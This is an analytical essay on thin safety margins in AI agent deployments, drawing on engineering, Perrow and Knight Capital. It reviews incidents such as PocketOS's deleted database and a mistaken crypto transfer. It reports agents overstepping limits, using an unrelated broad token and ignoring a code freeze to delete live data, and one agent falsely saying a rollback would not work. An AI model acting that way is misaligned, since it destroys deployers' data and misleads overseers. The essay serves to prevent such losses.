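# Thin margins of safety in AI deployments: how small errors become catastrophic, and how to measure and cap the exposure

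## What a margin of safety is, and when an AI deployment has a thin one

A margin of safety is the gap between the worst strain a system is likely to face and the most it can survive. Structural engineers and investors each use a version of this idea. It also applies to AI systems that act on the world by deleting files, sending payments or changing machine settings, because every AI model makes mistakes and some of these systems now have a great deal of power. An AI deployment has a thin margin of safety when one ordinary mistake could do about as much harm as the deployer or the public can bear, or more.

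Engineers write the margin as a ratio: the load that a part can bear, divided by the load on it. A beam that fails at 20 tonnes and carries 10 has a ratio of 2, a common figure for the members of a building. Pressure vessels get 3.5 to 4. Aircraft parts often get only 1.5, since a plane built to a ratio of 5 would probably be too heavy to leave the ground, and the aerospace industry makes up for the thin margin with strict quality control and preventive maintenance. (Terms vary. Engineers usually call this ratio the factor of safety, and many keep "margin of safety" for the surplus, the ratio minus one.)

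Benjamin Graham and David Dodd brought the phrase "margin of safety" into investing with *Security Analysis* (1934). Their margin is the gap between a share's value and its price. An investor who values a share at $100 and pays $60 can have overestimated its value by up to $40 without overpaying.

Borrowing reduces this margin. Suppose an investor puts in $1 million, borrows $49 million and buys $50 million of shares, which is leverage of 50 to 1. If the price falls by 2%, which is not unusual in a stock market, the shares lose $1 million and the investor's own money is gone. Without the loan, the same fall would have cost the investor $20,000.

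### The ratio for an AI deployment

The engineer's ratio carries over to AI once losses take the place of loads:

margin of safety = loss that the deployer or the public can absorb ÷ largest credible loss from one error

The inverse of the margin is the error leverage, the loss that one error can cause per unit of loss that someone can absorb. Suppose a company could survive losing $2 million and gives an AI system a password that would let one wrong command destroy $8 million worth of customer records. Its margin is 0.25 and its error leverage is 4. If the company replaces the password with one that opens an eighth of the records, the largest loss drops to $1 million and the margin rises to 2, even though the system errs just as often. Switching instead to a model that errs half as often would leave the margin at 0.25. Because the margin measures only how large a loss the company could absorb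 relative to the largest loss one error could cause, a deployer needs separate evidence about how often errors happen.

These are working definitions, as the field has no standard one. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) also borrow the engineer's factor of safety in *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of AI systems that act. Their "safety margin ratio" divides the trust that a system's current information and plan deserve by the destructive potential of the permission it is trying to use. The action runs if the ratio is high, goes to the user for confirmation if it is middling, and is blocked if it is low. This rule judges each action singly and doesn't account for how large a loss the deployer could withstand.

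The definition also has a weakness, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows by comparing AI systems with banks. A bank can hold capital against its losses because they are all in money and later money can make them good. An AI system might leak passwords, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in one session, and nobody has a defensible way to measure all three harms in the same unit. No reserve can bring leaked data back, either. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so it leaves open the case where software holds a payment until a person approves it. Even with that exception, a deployer has to work out separate margins for money, records and people, and worry most about the thinnest. Where the possible loss is a life, no amount is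 absorbable and the ratio is not much use as a measure.

### Agents, credentials and authority

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it observes, plans and acts over many steps with little or no human review. A tool is a function the model can request, such as searching a mailbox, running a program or deleting a record. To use one, the model produces a tool call, which is a short structured message that names the tool and gives the details, such as which record to delete. Ordinary software reads the message, carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model, which produces its next call.

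Most important systems require a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on the system. It works the same way whether an employee, a script or an AI model presents it. An AI agent's authority is everything its tools and credentials make technically possible, regardless of its instructions, and this determines how large its worst mistake can be. For example, if an engineer asks an agent to tidy up a test database, but the agent's token also opens the live one, the agent has authority over both.

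Suppose a support clerk wants to remove a customer's duplicate account, number 40172, and the model writes 40127, which belongs to a paying customer. If the model is an assistant that drafts text, it produces a note asking the database team to delete the wrong account. The clerk or the team may spot the error, and correcting it then takes a few minutes. If the model is an agent with a deletion tool and a valid token, it deletes the paying customer's account. The chance of the slip is the same in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee observe that with older models, which only produced estimates, time, review and reversibility usually separated a wrong number from a real loss. An agent removes that separation, so they argue for measuring how irreversible and far-reaching an action is, rather than how wrong the model was. An identifier can also refer to much more than one account, and at PocketOS, a software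 company, an agent with a broad credential deleted live data.

Everything in the clerk's case worked except for two digits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies system safety engineering to AI, stresses that many accidents happen while every part works as intended (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). The database was supposed to carry out any deletion requested with a valid token. Even the model may have been within its expected error rate.

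### What thins the margin

Four properties of a deployment do most of the thinning: large reach, high speed, irreversibility, and the lack of an independent check.

Reach, or blast radius, is how many records, how much money or how many people one error can affect before something stops it. It also matters what depends on whatever the error affects. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models respond when one feature of a risky task changes and the rest stays as close as possible to the original. In one example, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in the altered one, though the command is identical and affects one machine in both. Another example contrasts a personal draft with an email template that a whole company uses.

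Speed matters because people need time to notice errors. If an alert takes ten minutes to reach someone, an agent that makes two calls a second will make 1,200 calls before anyone looks, while a clerk working by hand might get through twenty.

Irreversibility comes in degrees. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Some have no effect on the world, like reading a file. Some have an exact inverse, like renaming a file, which can be renamed back. Others can only be compensated for at a cost, like a booking with a cancellation fee, and the last class has no remedy at all. One accident can fall into two classes at once. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on building software with machine learning, gives the example of a train collision, after which engineers can repair the train at great expense but nobody can bring back a dead passenger.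 *Revisable by Design* adds that an action moves to another class only when the tools change, for instance when a delete function keeps a copy, and not when the model or prompt improves.

It is often hard to tell from the outside how reversible an action is. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility, starting from the premise that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. The draft ratings disagreed with the tools' built-in descriptions for 118 of the 481 tools where a comparison was possible. The ratings are also shaky. A single AI-assisted reviewer approved 148, of which only 75 matched the draft, which itself suggests that reversibility is hard to judge. In the paper's experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and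 on what had changed since, so an action that is reversible now may not be a few hours later.

The remaining factor is whether anyone independent can review an action before it takes effect. When Shang and colleagues removed that review from their scenarios, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. This figure is not an accident rate, because the study used written scenarios and a panel of language models as judges. It does suggest that models do not reliably become more careful without that safeguard.

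A check also has to be truly independent. Two reviewers who each miss one error in a thousand will together miss one in a million only if their lapses are unrelated. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so a second copy of the agent's model may add very little. The textbook's better example is a train whose speed is controlled by a model, while a separate safety controller monitors a gyroscope and brakes if the train leans too far in a curve. The controller reacts to the train's motion regardless of the model's reasons for choosing a speed.

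### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, examines how small failures turn into disasters. The book grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it sorts systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, failures in different parts can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators anticipated. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can surface somewhere unexpected, while a fault in the middle of an assembly line does not interact with one near the end. A tightly coupled process has no slack. Its steps follow a fixed order with few substitutes, and once it starts, it has to finish within a certain period, according to PSNet's summary of the book for patient-safety readers.

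Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives a dam as an example of tight coupling without complexity, because when part of it fails, everyone can see why but nobody can stop what follows. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another dean can stand in for an absent one and correcting a mistaken decision can wait. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half of the core melted. Perrow concluded that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems of this kind, however hard people try to prevent them, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign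 the systems with the most catastrophic potential.

Tight coupling seems to be the half of Perrow's theory that applies most directly to AI. The agent that deletes the wrong account looks more like the dam than the reactor, because one component failed, the cause is plain afterwards, and nothing was in place to stop the harm. Perrow calls these component failure accidents and regards them as preventable and far more common than the other kind. Interactive complexity arises when an agent's output feeds other systems or other agents. Even then, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying Perrow to a particular deployment needs to explain the interactions involved.

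Other researchers doubted that such accidents are inevitable. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) spent time aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, where young and largely inexperienced crews land jets on a moving deck and half the officers leave every year. By 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, which involved about a million settings of the machinery that catches the aircraft, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. The researchers estimated that across the whole fleet about one setting in a million was seriously wrong and went uncorrected, based on what experienced crew remembered of the previous twenty years. As many as a dozen people may be listening as each setting goes over the communications net. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations if something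 looks wrong, with no penalty for a false alarm. The one-in-a-million rate is therefore the error rate of a whole system of people checking one another, and an agent acting alone with a credential has no comparable system around it.

A good safety record can also be luck. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, according to Perrow. They did not become catastrophes because the other necessary conditions happened to be missing. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied near misses with American nuclear weapons and sided with Perrow. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that one can read the same near misses as proof of good defences.

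Leveson and colleagues criticize both Perrow and his critics for treating coupling as a fixed trait of an industry, when engineers choose much of it. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact and kept aircraft far enough apart, such as five miles, for a controller to correct a wrong heading before it matters. Perrow agrees in his entry that separation rules loosened that system. Whoever deploys an AI agent can make the same choice. Delaying deletions by a day, for example, gives people time to catch a wrong account number.

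## Agents that hold credentials to live systems

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to take bookings, handle payments and track their vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on the company's code deleted its live database and the backups with a single command. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its account soon afterwards in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

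### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage that holds a database.

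The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. Crane says Railway's setup process gave no warning of this. The agent sent one request, naming the operation (volumeDelete) and a volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

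When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. The agent wrote this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the event, so it may not describe what produced the action. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, caution that even a fluent chain of reasoning can be post hoc. Here the explanation at least fits the other evidence, since the task was in staging but the volume was not.

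Crane's post describes the loss at its worst, when people arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the newest it could reach, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

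Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps offsite copies of customers' data in case a data centre fails, and these presumably made the recovery possible. If Abdelwahab's account is right, little or no data was permanently lost, and the harm was the disruption and the emergency work. That conclusion rests on Railway's word, because Crane wrote before the recovery. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the case, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, whose AI-generated summary records "significant data loss" but omits the recovery.

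### One guess and what multiplied it

The agent acted on an untested assumption about what a command would affect, a mistake people also make. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer reported in *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had tried to resolve a conflict between two volumes and used the same volumeDelete command on the wrong one, which held live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread shows no recovery. Railway's chief executive told Crane that the PocketOS deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", although Railway's documentation already warned that the command permanently deletes a volume and its data.

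Unlike the agent, an employee who hit a credential error in staging would probably have asked a colleague before trying a token from an unrelated file. Abdelwahab similarly writes that agents in general work from an interpretation of the task, and that this interpretation can drift.

The guess became a company-wide loss because of the token's scope, the location of the backups and the lack of any pause before deletion. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the scope. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively "root", meaning that its holder can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or a single project, down to one environment within it, and that this token covered the whole account because the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The server would have refused the request if the token had been for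 the staging environment alone. But these narrower tokens limit only where the holder can act, not which actions the holder can take there, so a token for changing the live site's domain could presumably still have deleted the live site's data. Only Railway's route for outside apps, as Abdelwahab describes it, lets a user grant particular permissions.

PocketOS relied on backups stored in the same volume as its data. Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Crane says this was buried. Abdelwahab says the command only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but PocketOS still could not reach them for 30 hours.

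Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API deleted volumes immediately, because automated scripts had always relied on it to carry out their requests. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now also covered the API. A simple confirmation step might have helped less, since an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person. Crane therefore calls for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a member of staff.

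Any one of these changes would have raised the margin of safety and reduced the loss, even though the model would have been just as likely to guess. A staging-only token would have protected the live data. A two-day delay would have turned the deletion into a short outage, and separate backups would have limited the loss to changes made since the last copy.

### Other deletions, with and without an agent

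Several similar stories have circulated since mid-2025. The mistakes that set them off have little in common, but the surroundings do.

| Case | What the agent could reach | Backups | Check before deletion | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database, from a development tool | A rollback worked, though the agent said it would not | A "freeze" that did not block the agent | The data |
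| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The whole live cloud system | Went with the database; Amazon had another copy | The founder saw the step and allowed it | Everything, after about a day |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The whole hosting account | In the same volume; the host kept others | None | Everything, says the host |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Live database, with direct access | Partial | None | Most of it |
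| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | No agent involved, says the broadcaster | Failed | Unknown | Raw footage, but not the edit |

Fortune reported in July 2025 that Replit's AI agent, which builds software from plain-language requests, had deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", so it should not have changed anything. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. Most of these details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central one, that an agent in development had deleted production data. He said Replit was now automatically separating development and production databases. The false statement about the rollback could have done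 as much harm as the deletion, because a user who believed it would have stopped trying to recover the data.

At DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses, a person did see the destructive step coming. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes how the founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to run Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform lists everything it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to build a second one. He stopped it, told the agent to remove the duplicates, and went to fetch the file.

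The agent unpacked the file and replaced the current one with it, which Grigorev did not notice. Terraform's list now described the live system. The agent then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. This looked logical to Grigorev. The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the automatic snapshots, along with two and a half years of homework and projects. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

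Grigorev could have stopped the command, but he believed, as the agent's message implied, that Terraform would remove only duplicates. His review therefore added no independent information. The account is his alone, though he blames himself in it. He writes that the agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the old system, and that he declined in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In the OECD's monitor, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) again describes the data as lost.

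There is less evidence for the July 2026 case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) traces it to a single report, by a Reddit user who had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a database tool, and ran its "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of a structure. The comparison uses a disposable "shadow" database. The agent named the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied it.

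Antipov (2026) adds in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that all 22 tables were affected, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables vanished completely because Prisma rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that did not include them. The agent stopped within minutes and reported the damage itself. The user recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Nobody else has publicly confirmed the story, but the mechanism is real. Will Madden, who leads the team behind Prisma, writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that the tool wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking.

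The Swedish case probably does not belong on a list of AI accidents. In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its servers and that the agent had deleted a complete edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) repeated the claim and put the loss five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November. AI's role was already in dispute by 14 October, when Euronews published *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but its finding is the best evidence available. The raw footage survived, and the show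 moved to 2027 to allow time for re-editing. If TV4 is right, a person with enough access and no working backup lost the edited season, much as PocketOS nearly lost its bookings.

### Why "never delete" does not reduce authority

According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in prompt and PocketOS's project rules contained instructions for the agent to avoid destructive commands that nobody had requested. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

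An instruction not to delete data reaches the model as text, along with the task and any files the agent has read, and makes a deletion call less likely. If the model produces the call anyway, ordinary software sends the request with the agent's token attached. The server checks the token but never receives the instruction, so the agent can still delete anything the token allows it to.

Suppose an agent with a token for a live database wrongly deletes the database once in 10,000 tasks, and a firm instruction reduces this to once in 100,000. The instruction is well worth adding, but a company that runs 100,000 tasks a year should still expect about one deletion a year, and each deletion will do as much damage as before. If the company replaces the token with one that lacks permission to delete, and leaves no token with that permission within the agent's reach, the server will refuse the request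 when the model makes the same mistake.

Written rules also cover only what the people who wrote them had in mind. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted after the deletion concerns git, a program that tracks changes to code, and gives examples such as overwriting a project's history. Deleting a storage volume clearly violates the rule's spirit but not its wording. A "never delete" rule would also have fit the Opus 5 case poorly, because the command there was nominally a comparison. To obey the rule, the agent would have had to know that Prisma empties the shadow database and notice which database it had named.

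Warnings from tools have a similar weakness. According to Madden, when a warning halts a program that is running unattended, the error message often includes the option that overrides it, such as "--force". An agent trying to finish its task may follow the message. In one case that Madden mentions, a request to change a single field ended in the loss of 87 tables. Madden blames badly designed tools for these losses, a diagnosis that serves Madden's interest in promoting a new version of Prisma without the reset command or the shadow database. But Madden also admits that no tool can stop a process that holds a database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command, and this claim is more credible because it does not help sell Prisma.

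The PocketOS deletion involved both a wrong guess by the model and a failure of access control. Security companies prefer to emphasise access control, and in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the head of Keeper Security calls the deletion an access control failure, not a problem of model hallucination. But a model that guessed less would cause fewer such incidents. Pan and colleagues sensibly recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account, through permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. Good instructions make errors rarer, and the permissions limit the damage from those that remain.

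### Counting incidents without counting use

Five stories cannot show how common such accidents are, and it is hard to tell even from longer lists. The most cited list, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, contains 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which AI systems harmed an organization without an outside attacker. Cyera sells products for securing AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The cases may still be accurate, but this is a reason to check how Cyera collected them.

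The company's researchers began with 7,246 public records from GitHub issues (where programmers report faults), incident databases, research papers, news stories and developers' discussions. They verified and kept 344, or about one in 21. Cyera's summary gives 188 as the number of cases without an external attacker, but a post by one of the people who compiled the list, also published under Cyera's findings, gives 188 as the number that "hit production", meaning live systems. An accident in a test environment would count only under the first definition, and an external attack on a live system only under the second. An exact match between the two groups would be possible but odd.

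Public reports are also unreliable data. In May 2026, a Railway customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's own agent had erased a live database. Railway's automated support account replied that the screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so the system had never applied them. Other reports may be accurate but have only one witness. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes losing an entire database while the agent was trying to reset a password. Widely reported incidents can also be counted more than once. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the single Opus 5 case, so anyone counting reports instead of events would count it three times.

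Errors in the other direction are probably larger, though nobody knows what fraction of accidents becomes public. A company that restores its data within an hour has little reason to tell anyone, so the public record over-represents dramatic accidents and those that happened to people who often post online.

Even with a perfect count of accidents, calculating a failure rate requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out while holding a credential to a live system. If agents carried out one million such tasks over Cyera's period, 188 accidents would mean about one in every 5,300 tasks. If they carried out one billion, it would be about one in every 5.3 million. The count is consistent with either rate, but a deployer would make very different decisions depending on which was true. Trends also need a denominator, because if accidents rise tenfold while use rises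 twentyfold, the risk per task has halved.

Surveys of companies do not supply the missing number. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey by the research firm EMA in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents go beyond their intended scope. This is a share of firms, and it depends heavily on how much each firm uses its agents. If every action independently has a probability *p* of going out of scope, and each firm's agents take *n* actions, the share of firms that see at least one such action is

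1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The result is 65% whether one action in a thousand goes wrong and each firm's agents take about 1,050 actions, or one in a million goes wrong and they take about 1.05 million. Going out of scope is also a much broader category than destroying data.

Pan and colleagues therefore use incident accounts only to sort causes, not to calculate rates. They contrast this with self-driving cars in California, where companies that test on public roads report each time a car leaves autonomous mode and how far their cars drove. They analyse 479 such events from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. For agents, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or the number of tool calls, which Pan and colleagues say deployers rarely record.

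## Agents that trade or move money

A backup can't undo a mistaken payment or trade the way it restored PocketOS's deleted database. When a payment goes to the wrong person, the sender recovers it only if that person returns it or an institution can reverse the transfer. A firm that buys the wrong shares has to sell them at whatever price the market offers and bear any loss.

Small financial errors can also easily become large losses. An instruction to pay or buy is a short message with a field for the amount, where entering 52,000,000 takes hardly more effort than entering 52,000. Software can then repeat the message faster than anyone can read it. An agent that pays a $200 invoice twice loses $200, but if it keeps paying twice a second, it loses about $24,000 in the first minute.

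Whether lost money can be recovered depends on settlement, the point at which a payment or trade becomes final. A cardholder can dispute a purchase weeks later, and a bank can sometimes recall a transfer. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, a transfer usually becomes final within seconds or minutes, and no operator can cancel it.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million in 2012 because its software sent small orders far too many times. In 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, made one transfer that gave away holdings worth a fortune on paper. A limit on the size of each transaction would have stopped that transfer but not Knight's orders.

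### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's failure involved conventional software, not AI, acting quickly and without review. At the time, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The failure is the best-documented case of its kind because of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

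The fault lay in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS split each customer's order, called the parent, into smaller child orders. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have sent child orders without end if anything had switched it on.

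In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a new programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that called for a second technician to check the work.

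The programme started on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that record never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

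The trades looked ordinary, averaging about 100 shares each, so a person checking them one at a time would have had little reason to object.

An internal system began warning Knight's staff at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. It sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. But their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from.

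Knight's technology staff then looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so more orders now activated it and the problem got worse. Nobody had correctly diagnosed the fault, which they needed to do to repair the software. Staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market knowing only that something was badly wrong, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do that.

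A smaller accident had already shown the weakness. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether it could stop mistaken orders from any system, whatever the cause.

### Lobstar Wilde's single transfer

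Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched Lobstar Wilde on 19 February 2026 as an AI agent that would trade cryptocurrency in public. The fullest account is Chloe's (2026) article for the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*. Pash gave the agent about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. The agent had full control of a Solana wallet and an account on X. Pash posted that it also had orders not to mess up. These orders, like the written rules at PocketOS, did not limit what the agent's credentials allowed it to do.

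Three days later, an X user called Treasure David replied to one of the agent's posts, saying that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. Within seconds the agent sent this user 52,439,283 tokens of LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble). This was about 5% of the total supply. The agent had apparently meant to send about 52,439 tokens, the equivalent of 4 SOL.

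Pash blamed a tool error that forced the agent's session to restart. Pash said the agent recovered its personality from its logs but not the state of its wallet, and then treated its whole holding as a small sum it could spend freely. Another X user suggested a simpler cause, a misplaced decimal point. Blockchains typically store an amount as a whole number of very small units, and software that puts the decimal point three places too far to the right will send a thousand times too much.

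The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If the agent sent its whole holding, it would be a remarkable coincidence for that holding to be a thousand times the intended gift, with the same first five digits. Someone may have worked out the figure of 52,439 backwards from the transfer. The figure is at least plausible as the intended gift, because the request was for about $320 if one SOL cost about $80, and 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $441 at the prices news reports used.

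Pash denied that this was a prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions in text the model reads in order to hijack it. The plea was silly, and most people would have ignored it, but it asked for only 4 SOL, and the agent sent the rest through its own error.

Reports value the transfer at between $250,000 and $441,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, gives the lower figure as the value at the time of the transfer. Chloe gives about $440,000, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* gives $441,000. All three report the same number of tokens, so they must have used different prices, about half a cent per token for the low figure and 0.84 cents for the high one. A memecoin's price can easily move that much in a day.

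The recipient sold tokens for only about $40,000, because there were few buyers and each sale lowered the price for the next. Pash would presumably have run into the same problem, so $40,000 is a better estimate of the cash the agent gave up that day than $441,000. But the publicity then pushed the price up again, and Chloe reports that the same tokens were soon worth more than $420,000 on paper. An owner who had planned to keep the tokens might count the larger loss. A day after the transfer, Sikder had found no sign that anyone had reversed it.

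### The caps finance already uses

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to limit this kind of loss, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. They must have controls "reasonably designed" to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

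Exchanges and firms add other controls, and each is suited to particular errors.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit on each order | An amount with extra digits | A flood of small orders |
| Limit on total exposure, checked before each order | Repeated orders, whatever the cause | Any error that stays below the limit |
| Duplicate check | The same order sent again | Repeats that differ in size or price |
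| Price collar | A mistyped or absurd price | The wrong quantity at a normal price |
| Exchange trading halt | A sharp move in prices, whoever caused it | Losses that barely move prices, and transfers outside the exchange |
| Firm-level kill switch | A continuing malfunction, even an unexplained one | Anything already final when it triggers |

Rule 15c3-5 was in force when Knight failed, and Knight had some of these controls. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software compared this limit with the orders going out. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so an automatic block at $2 million might have kept the loss to around $140,000. The real pace was surely uneven and a few more orders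 would have slipped through, but the loss would still have been far smaller.

An even simpler check would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. SMARS kept sending millions more orders after the customers' orders were complete, and a program could have detected the mismatch without any information about Power Peg. Similarly, if an AI agent pays bills, separate software could compare its outgoing payments with the invoices staff have approved, and stop the agent when the two do not match.

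Knight also had a price collar, which kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price on the market. This protects against pricing errors, such as a trader typing $10 instead of $100, but Power Peg's error was in quantity. The collar also did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 parent orders.

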